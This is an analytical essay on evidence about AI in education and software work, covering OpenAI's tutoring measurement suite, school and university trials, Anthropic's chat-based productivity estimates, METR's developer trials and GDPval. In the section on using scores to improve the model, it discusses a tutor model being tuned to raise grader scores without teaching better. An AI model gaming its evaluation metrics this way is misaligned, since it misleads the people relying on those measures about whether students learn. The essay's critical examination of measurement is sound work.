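OpenAI concluded from the trial that exam scores after a few short sessions leave out too much. A student might remember more facts but become less persistent, for example, or come to rely on the chatbot for motivation. With the University of Tartu in Estonia and Stanford University's SCALE Initiative, an education research centre, the company developed what it calls the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite. It has five parts:

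| Part | What it does | Can it compare students with and without ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Change how the model teaches | No, it measures nothing |
| Interaction classifiers | Find "learning moments" in chats and label features such as engagement | No |
| Quality graders | Score whether the learner reached the goal and the model taught well | No |
| Longitudinal graders | Track how one learner's chats change over time, for example in persistence | No |
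| Standardised tests | Measure abilities such as critical thinking and memory before, during and after access | Yes, if a control group takes them too |

Three of the suite's five parts work only on conversations with the model. Students without ChatGPT have no conversations to grade, so these parts cannot measure how much better off students are with it. These parts can compare two versions of ChatGPT, or the same student in January and June. The standardised tests come from third parties, and OpenAI says the suite can also use exam results from schools. A benefit evaluation would have to rely mainly on these tests and exam results.

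Google's trial shows the limits of grading chats. Google used one of its own models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to classify the pupils' conversations, and it labelled 91.4% of them, weighted by length, as aimed at building understanding or skill. The share of conversations in which pupils mainly wanted a solution fell from 25% in the first week to 6% in the last. Pupils may have become keener to learn, or they may have found that Guided Learning rarely gives solutions and stopped asking for them. Because pupils shared devices, Google could not check whether those with better conversations got better test scores.

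OpenAI and its partners are testing the suite in Estonia with nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18. The students' app is based on ChatGPT, but when a student requests an essay on Greek gods, it first asks what the essay is for, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, an account of the Estonian programme. By March 2026, two months after the national release, 7,700 students had activated accounts. Just under half of them used the app each week, or fewer than one in five of the students in the programme. Results on learning were due later in 2026.

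Between 64% and 90% of Estonian students already used tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork, so a student without the new app would probably use an ordinary chatbot. The trial is therefore better suited to comparing guided AI with unguided AI than to comparing AI with no AI. The first comparison is also more useful to a country that has decided it cannot realistically ban chatbots.

### A yardstick made by the seller

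Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* expresses distrust of a company that has to "invent a new measure to show that your product works". The suspicion is understandable, because OpenAI introduced the suite in the same announcement that reported no clear effect in neuroscience.

OpenAI can answer that it did not build the suite alone, that it plans to release the suite publicly, and that exams don't capture everything. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review of research relevant to primary and secondary schools, independent researchers Walker, Fesler and colleagues at the SCALE Initiative also recommend measuring motivation, trust and wellbeing.

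But one of the clearest warnings in that review came from an ordinary exam rather than a new kind of measure. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,000 high school students in Turkey different ways to practise maths. Those with a standard GPT-4 chatbot did better in practice, then did 17% worse in an exam without it. A version that gave hints largely avoided this harm. To find out whether a benefit lasts, a school could give a similar test without AI six months later.

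The chat grades could still be useful if they predict such results. OpenAI would have to show that when a change to the model raises the grades, exam results rise too, which is the test any surrogate outcome in medicine should pass. A correlation between students' chat grades and their exam results would not be enough on its own, since motivated students probably do well at both.

### Using the scores to improve the model

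OpenAI wants the suite to provide a way "to improve models based on those outcomes". The SCALE Initiative's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education* describes similar plans for the company's wider research network, whose findings are meant to inform OpenAI's products. Training the model to score well could make it a better tutor, as BlueDot hopes will happen with its beneficial evals.

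The model may get better at scoring well without getting better at teaching. Suppose a grader gives high marks to a tutor that asks questions before explaining, and OpenAI adjusts the model until its grade rises from 70 to 90. The grade would be the same whether students learned more or the model simply asked more questions. Similarly, Penda's clinicians may have learned to write notes that an OpenAI model would grade well.

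Tutoring research suggests the risk is real, because experts don't know which teaching style works best. Walker and colleagues describe a trial by Cao and colleagues (2026) with 199 American college students. Those who received the answer and an explanation immediately scored higher afterwards than those who got encouragement and hints first, although the second group felt more encouraged. Hints had worked better in the Turkish trial. A German trial found no clear difference between an ordinary chatbot and one with added prompts about learning strategies. A grader that always rewarded hints would have made the model a worse tutor for the students in Cao's trial.

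In Estonia, developers already adjust the app when it falls short of 19 criteria for good tutoring that educational psychologists wrote. The app's score on those criteria will therefore tend to rise whether or not students learn more.

One remedy is to withhold some measures from the people who tune the model. The University of Tartu could set an exam that OpenAI neither sees nor trains on, and check whether exam scores improve when the chat grades do. Exams can also mislead if a tutor drills students on the expected questions. Oxford MeasurEd reduced that risk in Sierra Leone by devoting half of its test to maths beyond the trial's topics.

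### Better assignments at Bocconi University

OpenAI's later trial with Bocconi University in Milan shows how much the choice of measure matters. In *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026) gave 1,053 first-year students 45 minutes to suggest how the university's shop could attract more alumni. Some could use ChatGPT, some got a short lesson in causal reasoning (explaining why an idea should work and when it might fail), some got both, and the rest got neither. Four of the paper's 12 authors worked for OpenAI during the research, one of them as a contractor.

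Master's students marked the answers from 1 to 5. ChatGPT raised the mark by 0.86 points, from about 2.09. The lesson in causal reasoning did not raise marks, but unlike ChatGPT, it led to a wider range of ideas. Renda points out in *Better evaluations with ChatGPT. Critical thinking broadens ideas*, an article from the university, that the marking scheme rewarded conventional answers. The lesson might have raised marks more than ChatGPT did if the scheme had rewarded originality.

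Unlike in the Turkish exam, students in the Bocconi task could still use ChatGPT during the assessment, so their marks measure the quality of assisted work. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) announces the result under the heading "AI helped students close an expertise gap", but the trial did not test whether the students had become more expert. The researchers could have tested this by setting a second problem a week later without ChatGPT.

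OpenAI adds that the students "weren't simply handing over their assignments", since they chose what to ask and what to submit. The trial did not include answers written by ChatGPT alone, which Vaccaro and colleagues recommend as a comparison, so it cannot show whether the students' choices improved the marks.

The trial was also smaller than it looks, because the researchers randomised whole classes and there were only 13. With about three classes in each group, one unusually good class could shift a group's average. This probably doesn't explain the effect of ChatGPT, which was large, but it could more easily explain smaller differences between the groups.

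### Reviews of the wider research

Walker and colleagues found 52 papers with strong evidence on cause and effect, up from 20 in their previous review in March. Only 32 of the 868 papers added to their collection for the November update met this standard. Most of these new studies took place outside schools, mainly in universities.

Students more often benefit when they use AI to understand something than when they have it do the work for them, but neither use helps consistently. Google's trial was among those that found a benefit. In a larger American trial, Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) gave some of 6,997 pupils aged roughly 11 to 14 an AI tutor on a maths practice website. The tutor slowed their practice and did not improve their learning overall.

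In Google's focus groups, teachers described pupils rushing to class for Gemini lessons. Students often enjoy learning with AI even when they learn no more than other students, so this enthusiasm is weak evidence that the pupils learned more.

Follow-up tests have found learning gains from using AI three days to a week later, but no one has shown that the gains last longer. In one trial, Brazilian undergraduates who had prepared a presentation with ChatGPT did worse than their classmates on a surprise test after 45 days. Google finished collecting its data within days of the last lessons in Sierra Leone, so its trial does not show how much the pupils still knew by the summer.

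The Harvard economist David Deming (2026) is more optimistic in *The education of an AI skeptic*. He read 75 studies and judged 49 to be broadly positive, 16 mixed or null and 10 negative. In January he had seen mainly evidence that unguided AI harmed learning, but these studies changed his mind. He still thinks letting AI do the thinking is a bad way to study.

Studies with disappointing results often go unpublished, which could make the count too favourable. Deming checked for this by looking at 14 preregistered studies. Nine were positive, or 64%, almost the same as the 65% among all 75. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because with only 14 studies the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. Deming also counted only preregistered trials that had reported their results. A stronger check would follow every trial in the registry, including any that never reported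 results.

Other evidence suggests that the published record favours positive findings. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit by Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at a community college in Indiana. Meta-analyses combine the results of many studies, and all 39 on AI in education found substantial benefits. O'Neill examined 14 of them and found serious flaws, including impossible statistics and references to papers that don't exist. Some of the studies in these meta-analyses had weak comparison groups. In one, nursing students who spent three hours a week with an instructor using AI did better than students who had no sessions. O'Neill also found that two-thirds of journals' calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited research on its benefits.

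Google's trial looks very good compared with that literature. It had a fair comparison group, a published plan and a test that Google did not write. A company with money and access to schools can produce better evidence than dozens of academic papers, even if its marketing department then publicizes the most favorable result.

The outside evidence also isn't entirely independent of the companies. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, supported the Sierra Leone trial and is one of three funders of the Stanford review. The SCALE Initiative helped OpenAI develop its measurement suite. Its director, Susanna Loeb, co-wrote the review and praises the joint research in OpenAI's announcement. The review's mixed conclusions give no sign that the funding influenced it, but a school that wants advice from people with no ties to either company has fewer sources than the number of studies suggests.

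### Trials for the people who choose the tools

The University of Maryland asked one of its researchers, Jing Liu, to test the university's own AI assistant before giving it to all 40,000 students. In autumn 2025, Liu randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add the assistant to their courses. Barshay reports that the assistant reduced students' engagement and lowered their grades. The trial was small, but the university learned of a possible problem while it could still hold the tool back.

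American school districts can rarely run such trials for each product they consider, so Accelerate has commissioned studies on their behalf, covering about 21,000 students in 14 states. Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) promises to publish a summary of every study, even if the results are disappointing. The districts and companies agreed to take part before they knew the results, which makes failures less likely to go unpublished. However, Accelerate chose products that schools were already using, so the results may not apply to a typical new product.

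These studies compare students who used a tool with similar students who did not, without random assignment. In the Arizona study of a maths tutor called Goblins, pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all, but they may simply have been more motivated. Google's estimates for 12 hours avoid this particular error because they start from a comparison between randomly chosen classes. Accelerate hopes to commission a randomised trial of Goblins next.

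In England, the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds research in schools, announced three randomised trials on 27 November 2026. They will run in the spring and summer of 2027 and pay particular attention to disadvantaged pupils:

- The University of Leeds and its partners will compare biology lessons with and without AI in up to 20 schools, and test what pupils remember about three weeks later.
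- The Behavioural Insights Team will compare guided AI, standard AI and no AI for science revision in up to 63 schools. Pupils will take a test without AI one to two weeks afterwards.
- The research company Verian will test Gemini's Guided Learning for maths homework in up to 51 schools over six weeks, against the usual homework support.

The revision trial can separate whether AI helps at all from whether the guided version is better than the standard one, which Google's could not. Verian's trial will test the same product as in Sierra Leone, but the charity has chosen the evaluator. Since the pupils will be doing homework, it should also show how many of them use Guided Learning when no teacher has set aside lesson time for it.

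## Software developers: estimates from chats and controlled trials

School trials can use an exam to measure what pupils gain from AI. For software developers, researchers usually compare how long a task takes with AI with how long it would have taken without it. Anthropic estimates both times from records of people's chats, and calculates that Claude cuts the time for a typical task by about 80%. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them faster.

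The tools have improved a great deal since then, and METR's later data suggest a speed-up. But estimates based on chats and on workers' own impressions are still much higher than what METR's trials have measured.

### Two questions for Claude

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) covers 100,000 conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Anthropic gave Claude the text of each one and asked two questions. The first was how many hours a competent professional with the right skills, background and tools would need to do the work alone. The second was how many minutes the user had spent on it, including time for reading, thinking and typing. The time saved is

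1 − (time with Claude) / (time without Claude).

Claude estimated that the tasks would each have taken about 90 minutes without AI and cost $55 in wages. If it estimates that a report would have taken 90 minutes and that the user spent 18, the time saving is 1 − 18/90, or 80%, which is close to the average.

Some savings were much larger than 80% and some much smaller. Claude estimated a time saving of about 95% for compiling information from reports and 20% for checking diagnostic images. At the extreme, it judged that users developed a curriculum in 11 minutes that would otherwise have taken 4.5 hours. All these figures come from comparing one guess with another, because nobody timed the users.

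### Scaling up to the economy

Anthropic then matched the conversations to O*NET, a US database that lists the tasks in each occupation, and added up the gains:

total gain = sum over all tasks of (task's share of US wages) × ln(time without Claude / time with Claude)

Claude also estimated how people in each occupation divide their working time. For example, it estimated that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. If AI cuts the time this work takes by 80%, programmers do it five times as fast. The natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61, and 0.23 × 1.61 = 0.37, which corresponds to about 45% more output per programmer. Anthropic weighted each occupation by its share of US wages, assumed no gain from tasks that didn't appear in the chats, and spread the total over ten years.

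The result was an extra 1.8 percentage points of annual growth in US labour productivity, which would roughly double the recent rate. The estimate assumes that the whole economy adopts AI within ten years and that the models never improve, and Anthropic does not offer it as a forecast.

The 45% figure assumes that programmers keep spending 23% of their time on code, write five times as much of it, and find a use for the extra code without doing any more testing or planning. If every project instead needs the same mix of work, a project that took 100 hours would take about 82 (77 for other work and 4.6 for code), and output per hour would rise by only 23%.

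In January, Anthropic (2026) took up this problem in *Economic primitives*, part of its Economic Index series of reports on how people use Claude. The report also accounted for tasks that Claude failed. Claude judged that it had succeeded at 67% of tasks in chats and 49% of tasks sent by businesses' own software.

| Assumption | Extra growth per year, from chats | Extra growth per year, from business software |
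|---|---|---|
| Claude always succeeds, and extra output of one kind is still useful | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Claude sometimes fails | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Slow tasks hold back the rest | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The third row uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which means people can only partly make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing corrections that cut its headline figure by more than half.

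Even the corrected figures may be too high, because Anthropic multiplied each gain by the success rate, which counts a failure as no gain rather than as a loss. If a task takes an hour by hand and 12 minutes with Claude, and Claude succeeds two times in three, Anthropic's adjustment treats the average time as about 20 minutes. The average would be 32 minutes if everyone whose attempt failed had to start again by hand. Anthropic's adjustment is reasonable only if people can split a task up and give Claude the parts it can do.

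The 1.8 points in the first row do not confirm the earlier estimate either. Anthropic counted only tasks that appeared in at least 200 of a million conversations, a cut-off it chose because the result matched the earlier estimate. With a cut-off of 15 conversations, the figure would have been about 5 points.

### How Anthropic checked Claude's guesses

Anthropic tested, on 1,800 conversations, different wordings of the question that asks Claude how long a task would take without AI. The answers to the different wordings correlated at 0.89 to 0.93. This shows that Claude's estimates are consistent, but they could still be systematically too high or too low.

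A better check used 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded the time they spent. Claude estimated the time for each task from only its title and a short description. Its estimates put the tasks in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. On a second measure, which accounts for how far apart the times are, Claude did clearly worse than the developers, scoring 0.46 against their 0.67.

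Neither correlation would show that Claude's estimates were all too high, since doubling every estimate leaves both unchanged. Anthropic noticed that Claude tended to overestimate. If its estimates of the time without AI were twice the true figure, a reported saving of 80% would actually be 60%. The check also covered only software, and only the first of the two questions. Anthropic had no records of how long users had spent with Claude.

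### What happens after the chat

Anthropic asked Claude to include the time users spent running code or applying suggestions outside the chat, but Claude has to estimate this from the chat alone. The chat doesn't show whether a developer then spent the afternoon looking for a mistake in the code, or started again the next day in a new conversation. Anthropic acknowledges that its figures leave out some of this checking and rework, and that randomised trials have typically found smaller time savings.

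METR (2026) tried a version of the method on its own staff in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents*. Seven employees supplied 5,305 transcripts from January 2026 of their work with Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that edits files and runs programs by itself. A model estimated how long the work would have taken without AI. METR measured the time with AI by counting every ten-minute period in which the person typed a message. This is better than a guess, but it misses long stretches of reading without typing.

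By this method, the employees worked between 1.5 and 13 times as fast. The researcher who did the analysis considers these figures a soft upper limit on the true gain. When employees estimated their own time savings for a few days, every estimate was lower than the model's.

One reason estimates from transcripts can overstate the benefit of AI is that people with an agent take on work they would otherwise have skipped. A developer might have an agent build a dashboard that would have taken two days by hand. An estimate from the transcript would count two days saved, but without AI the developer would not have built the dashboard, so the benefit is only what the dashboard is worth. In a small sample of METR's transcripts, such work made up about 47% of the time one employee's tasks were estimated to take without AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that used a model to estimate engineers'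 effort, likewise notes that without AI, engineers would build less or build differently.

People also do much of their work without an agent. In METR's example, a researcher codes four times as fast with AI for half of an eight-hour day and spends the other half in meetings. Without AI, the same day's work would take 16 + 4 = 20 hours, so the overall speedup is 20/8, or 2.5 times.

### The latest Economic Index

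The most recent edition of the Index (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, has no new estimate of time saved. Many people now give Claude long tasks to do by itself, and Anthropic says that chat transcripts no longer fully show how they use AI. It surveyed users instead, and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to records of their Claude use.

Of these users, 86% said AI had made them faster, 82% that it had widened the scope of their work and 69% that it had improved the quality. Anthropic excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions in the weeks it studied, so the results mostly leave out people who had tried Claude and found it useless. The answers are also self-assessments, as Anthropic points out, and METR had already shown that those can be far wrong.

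### METR's 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers worked on open-source projects they already knew well, where anyone can read the code and offer changes. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers had contributed to them for an average of five years.

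Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and were paid $150 an hour. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The recorded time included making any changes that code reviewers requested, so it covered some of the rework that doesn't appear in chats.

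| Who judged the effect of AI | Change in time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists, forecasting | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts, forecasting | 38% less |
| The developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| The developers, after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A task that takes two hours without AI would take about 2 hours 23 minutes with it, but the developers would believe it had taken 1 hour 36 minutes. They were good at judging which tasks would take longest, but wrong about whether AI helped.

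The developers could ignore the AI whenever they liked, so it should never have slowed down someone who knew when it was useful. Becker and colleagues conclude that over-optimism probably contributed to the slowdown. Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The AI also lacked the unwritten knowledge that the developers had built up over years of working on the projects.

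The trial had only 16 developers, and they reported their own times, though other ways of measuring time gave similar results. The 44% who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the rest, which suggests that inexperience with the tool doesn't explain the slowdown. The trial is better evidence about experts on large, familiar projects than about beginners or new projects, where Becker and colleagues thought AI might well save time.

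Measuring productivity by lines of code would have reversed the finding. When developers could use AI, they took longer to finish tasks but wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take.

### Developers who refused to work without AI

The 2025 result is now out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR published the results in February 2026 in *We are changing our developer productivity experiment design*.

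| Developers | Tools | Change in time with AI | Range that fits the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 16 | Early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| 10 of them, again | Late 2025 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new recruits | Late 2025 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both of the later ranges include zero, so on these figures alone AI might have made no difference. METR believes developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but that its trial could no longer measure how much faster.

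Some developers refused to do half of their work without AI. Of those who stayed, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

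For example, suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for three of them and does nothing for the other seven. The true saving is 3 hours out of 20, or 15%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the trial will measure no saving.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. This assumes the developers are at least partly right about where AI helps. They misjudged its average effect in the first trial, so their reluctance to work without it is weak evidence of how much time they would have lost. Still, ten developers whose group had once been slower with AI were now probably faster with it.

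The newer agents also made time harder to measure. A developer may start an agent on one task and work on another while waiting, and then has to decide which task those minutes belong to.

### Learning a new programming library

In January 2026, Anthropic published its own trial, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), which measured learning as well as speed. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 developers who had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Alex Tamkin works at Anthropic and also co-wrote the company's estimate of time saved.

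Each developer wrote two short programs with Trio, and half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant while they did so. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could produce complete, correct answers. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on how Trio works and how to find mistakes in code that uses it.

The group with AI scored 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. (Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15% rather than 17%, so one of the figures is probably slightly off.) The difference was statistically significant, and the largest gap was on questions about finding errors. Developers without AI had run into more errors while working and had to fix them on their own.

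The AI group did not finish significantly faster (p = 0.391, meaning chance alone would often produce a gap of that size). Some of its members spent up to 11 minutes dealing with the assistant.

Two details of the design may have hidden some of the time AI saved. Four of the 26 developers without AI were still working when the 35-minute limit ran out, so their true times would have been longer. And in a pilot with 20 people, those with AI had been significantly faster, because the others struggled with ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin wanted to study how people learn Trio, so they then gave everyone hints on that syntax. This was sensible for their purpose, but it removed a difficulty that AI is good at solving and that developers still face at work.

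How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had one. The four who left all the coding to it averaged 19.5 minutes and scored 39%. The seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 22 minutes and scored 65%, almost as much as the group without AI. Shen and Tamkin did not assign these habits at random, so those seven may have scored higher because they were more eager to learn.

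*(Im)Paired Programming*, a July 2026 study of newer tools, similarly reports that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding. In the June survey, by contrast, 68% of Claude users said they learned more with AI, and those who delegated most were about as likely to say so as the rest. Both groups could be right about the subjects they have in mind, but people can't easily notice what they didn't learn from a task they handed over.

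Shen and Tamkin's trial is good evidence that a lab can publish an unwelcome result about AI assistance. They preregistered the study, including the marking scheme for the quiz. The result was less awkward for Anthropic than it might have been, since the assistant ran on a competitor's model from 2024. But Anthropic sells coding assistance too, and the paper gives no reason to think that Claude would have left people with a better understanding. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss of understanding with agents, which don't require users to think about each question.

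### Newer agents in the workplace

Earlier trials had found large gains from older tools. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites one in which people finished a set task 56% faster and another in which developers' output rose by 26%. It argues that such studies tested only chat and code completion, which is slightly too strong, since METR's developers could use Cursor's agent in 2025.

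The workplace evidence on newer agents comes mainly from records of what people produced. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming by telling an AI what the software should do, cites data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were producing more, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than output.

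These percentages alone can't show whether AI did more harm than good, because the effect depends on how many hours a developer spends on each task. Suppose AI cuts the time spent writing code by 10% and raises the time spent reviewing it by 50%. A developer who writes for 30 hours a week and reviews for 2 saves 3 hours and loses 1. A senior colleague who writes for 10 hours and reviews for 20 saves 1 hour and loses 10. The rise in incidents per change is more worrying than the rise in bugs per developer, because people who write more code will naturally produce more bugs, whereas incidents per change already accounts for the number of changes.

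Drawbacks can also take longer to appear than benefits. *Agentic Much?* (2026) describes a study of projects that adopted Cursor. Work sped up during the first two months, while the code grew more complex and automated checks raised more warnings. A trial of a few weeks would mostly have measured the speedup.

Anthropic's staff are among the heaviest users of agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Staff produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person. Individual employees' output also rose as they adopted new tools, so the increase doesn't just reflect productive people adopting AI first. But sales per person would also have risen if more customers wanted Claude, and without a comparison group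 Anthropic can't separate the effect of demand from the effect of AI.

Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Many presumably leave some of it unread, and they now spend time building tools to monitor it instead. An estimate of time saved should subtract those hours, as well as the time lost to any mistakes that nobody read closely enough to catch.

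Workers' impressions have risen faster than the measured gains. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work. They estimated that AI had multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The first estimate could be right even though AI was slowing down developers in METR's first trial at the time, because the value of work is different from its speed. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

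### Where the methods agree

| Source | Time without AI | Time with AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chats, 2025 | Claude's guess | Claude's guess | 80% less time |
| METR's transcripts, January 2026 | A model's guess | Periods with typed messages | 33–92% less |
| METR's first trial, early 2025 | Recorded | Recorded | 19% more |
| METR's second trial, from August 2025 | Recorded, with some tasks withheld | Recorded | 4–18% less, both uncertain |
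| Shen and Tamkin's trial | Recorded, with a 35-minute limit | Recorded | No clear difference |

The rows cover different people, tasks and tools, so they don't estimate the same quantity. But the two largest savings come from the two studies where a model estimated how long people would have taken without AI. METR's staff thought the model's estimates were too high, and METR's first trial shows that developers' own estimates can also be too high. The 80% is therefore best read as a generous upper limit, at least for skilled developers on familiar work.

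METR's recordings from 2025, Faros AI's figures and the growing backlog of reading at Anthropic also show that checking takes up a growing share of the work. Checking is the part that chat analysis is least able to measure. Chat analysis is much better at showing which tasks people bring to Claude and how that changes, and a lab can repeat it every few months at little cost.

METR has proposed shorter trials with higher pay, or assigned tasks that developers cannot withhold. Labs could also run trials on their own staff, because they use new models internally before release. Anthropic could choose at random which of its teams get a new model first, while the others keep the old one, and then compare how much finished work each team delivers and how much of it later needs fixing. Nobody would have to give up AI, so few would refuse to take part. The trial would measure only what the new model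 adds to the old one. That is the right comparison for a release decision, because customers who don't get the new model will keep using the old one.

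## Companies studying their own products: OpenAI's economists and drug trials

AI labs that run trials like these profit when the results look good. Drug companies have the same conflict, yet they pay for most of the evidence about their own products. The drug and device industry funds six times as many clinical trials as the US government (Devji and Busse, 2017, *Cochrane in CORR*). Medical researchers have had decades to find out how a sponsor's money affects results and which rules limit the damage.

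Economists at AI companies work under few such rules. OpenAI's team publishes a good deal about the effects of AI on work, and in 2025 one of its members left, complaining that this research was not independent enough.

### What OpenAI's economists publish

OpenAI began studying the economic effects of its models before ChatGPT existed. In *A research agenda for assessing the economic impacts of code generation models* (2022), it invited outside researchers to help study Codex, a model that could then solve 28.8% of a sample of programming problems. The company now has a chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and a team that studies jobs, how firms adopt AI, and how AI might speed up science.

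In *The “How” and “Why”*, the team says it wants to "inform, but not overclaim" and accepts that a small group inside an AI lab can't be the only source of truth. But it also states in the post that AI already does economically valuable work as well as trained professionals or better. OpenAI's main evidence for that claim is probably GDPval, a benchmark it published in autumn 2025 that measures something narrower.

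### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they picked the occupations that have the highest total earnings and consist mainly of work on a computer. GPT-4o classified each occupation's tasks as digital or non-digital, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% were digital, with more weight on important and frequent tasks.

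Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. A typical task includes reference files and requires a finished document, such as a one-page stage plan for a touring band showing every microphone, amplifier and monitor. At least three people reviewed each task. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, and the scores in its paper come from those.

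An expert grades a model by reading the request and comparing the model's document with one by a human professional in the same occupation, without being told which is which. A comparison takes more than an hour on average. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. Experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. They could sometimes guess which model had written a document, because Grok's documents occasionally included its name.

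The best model in the paper was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of the time, while OpenAI's own GPT-5 did so about 39% of the time. A company that wanted to rig the test against its competitors would be unlikely to publish that result. But all AI companies benefit if the public believes that AI can do professional work, and comparing their models fairly doesn't prevent that shared interest from biasing the test.

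### The scores since 2025

Scores rose quickly. Fortune (2025) reported the figures for GPT-5.2, and OpenAI published those for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 when it launched the latter.

| OpenAI model | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

Comparisons with people then disappeared from OpenAI's launch tables. In July, *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead gave a rating from GDPval-AA, a version of the test run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. This version compares models with one another and turns the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. According to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 led in November with 1866 points, on a scale that fixes another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. On the usual Elo formula, a model with a lead of 266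 points should win

1 / (1 + 10^(−266/400)) ≈ 82%

of its comparisons with the other. That says nothing about how either would do against a professional. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says that a "judge panel" makes the comparisons, and its panels for a similar benchmark consist of three AI models.

When OpenAI launched its next flagship model in September, the tables in *GPT-6 Astra* included no GDPval score of either kind. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Astra about 45 points below its predecessor on GDPval-AA, which means Astra would win about 44% of comparisons between the two. Astra finished the tasks in far fewer steps than its predecessor.

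The same launch page included the firm's overall index of model ability, on which Astra scored 61.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7, so OpenAI did not hide every comparison it lost. It may have dropped the benchmark because the result was bad or because it preferred newer ones. Outsiders can't tell which, because a company that chooses which benchmarks to report at each launch can drop one without giving a reason.

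### How much time a good document saves

GPT-5 produced its documents about 90 times as fast as the professionals did. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that this figure ignores the time someone needs to check the document, and to redo the work if it isn't good enough. If an expert tries the model once and then falls back on doing the task by hand, the expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H,

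where M is the model's time, R the time to review its work, w the share of documents that are good enough, and H the time the expert would need alone. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes, R was 109, w was 0.39 and H was 404. So

T = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

and 404/360 is 1.12. The speed-up falls from 90 times to 1.12 times, a saving of about 11%. If the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, it rises to 1.39 times.

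The same formula shows what a better model can add:

| Share of documents good enough to use | Speed compared with an expert alone |
|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 0.87 times |
| 39.0% (GPT-5) | 1.12 times |
| 84.9% (GPT-5.5's score, if a tie is good enough) | about 2.3 times |
| 100% | about 3.6 times |

The last two rows use GPT-5's times, so they are only illustrations. But they show that with a strong model, the expert spends most of the remaining time checking its work. Even if the model never lost a comparison, the expert would spend 109 minutes on review.

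That may be too pessimistic. The review times come from graders who had to learn what the task was about, while a worker who had set the task would already know. An expert can also repair a weak document instead of starting again, and human work needs checking too.

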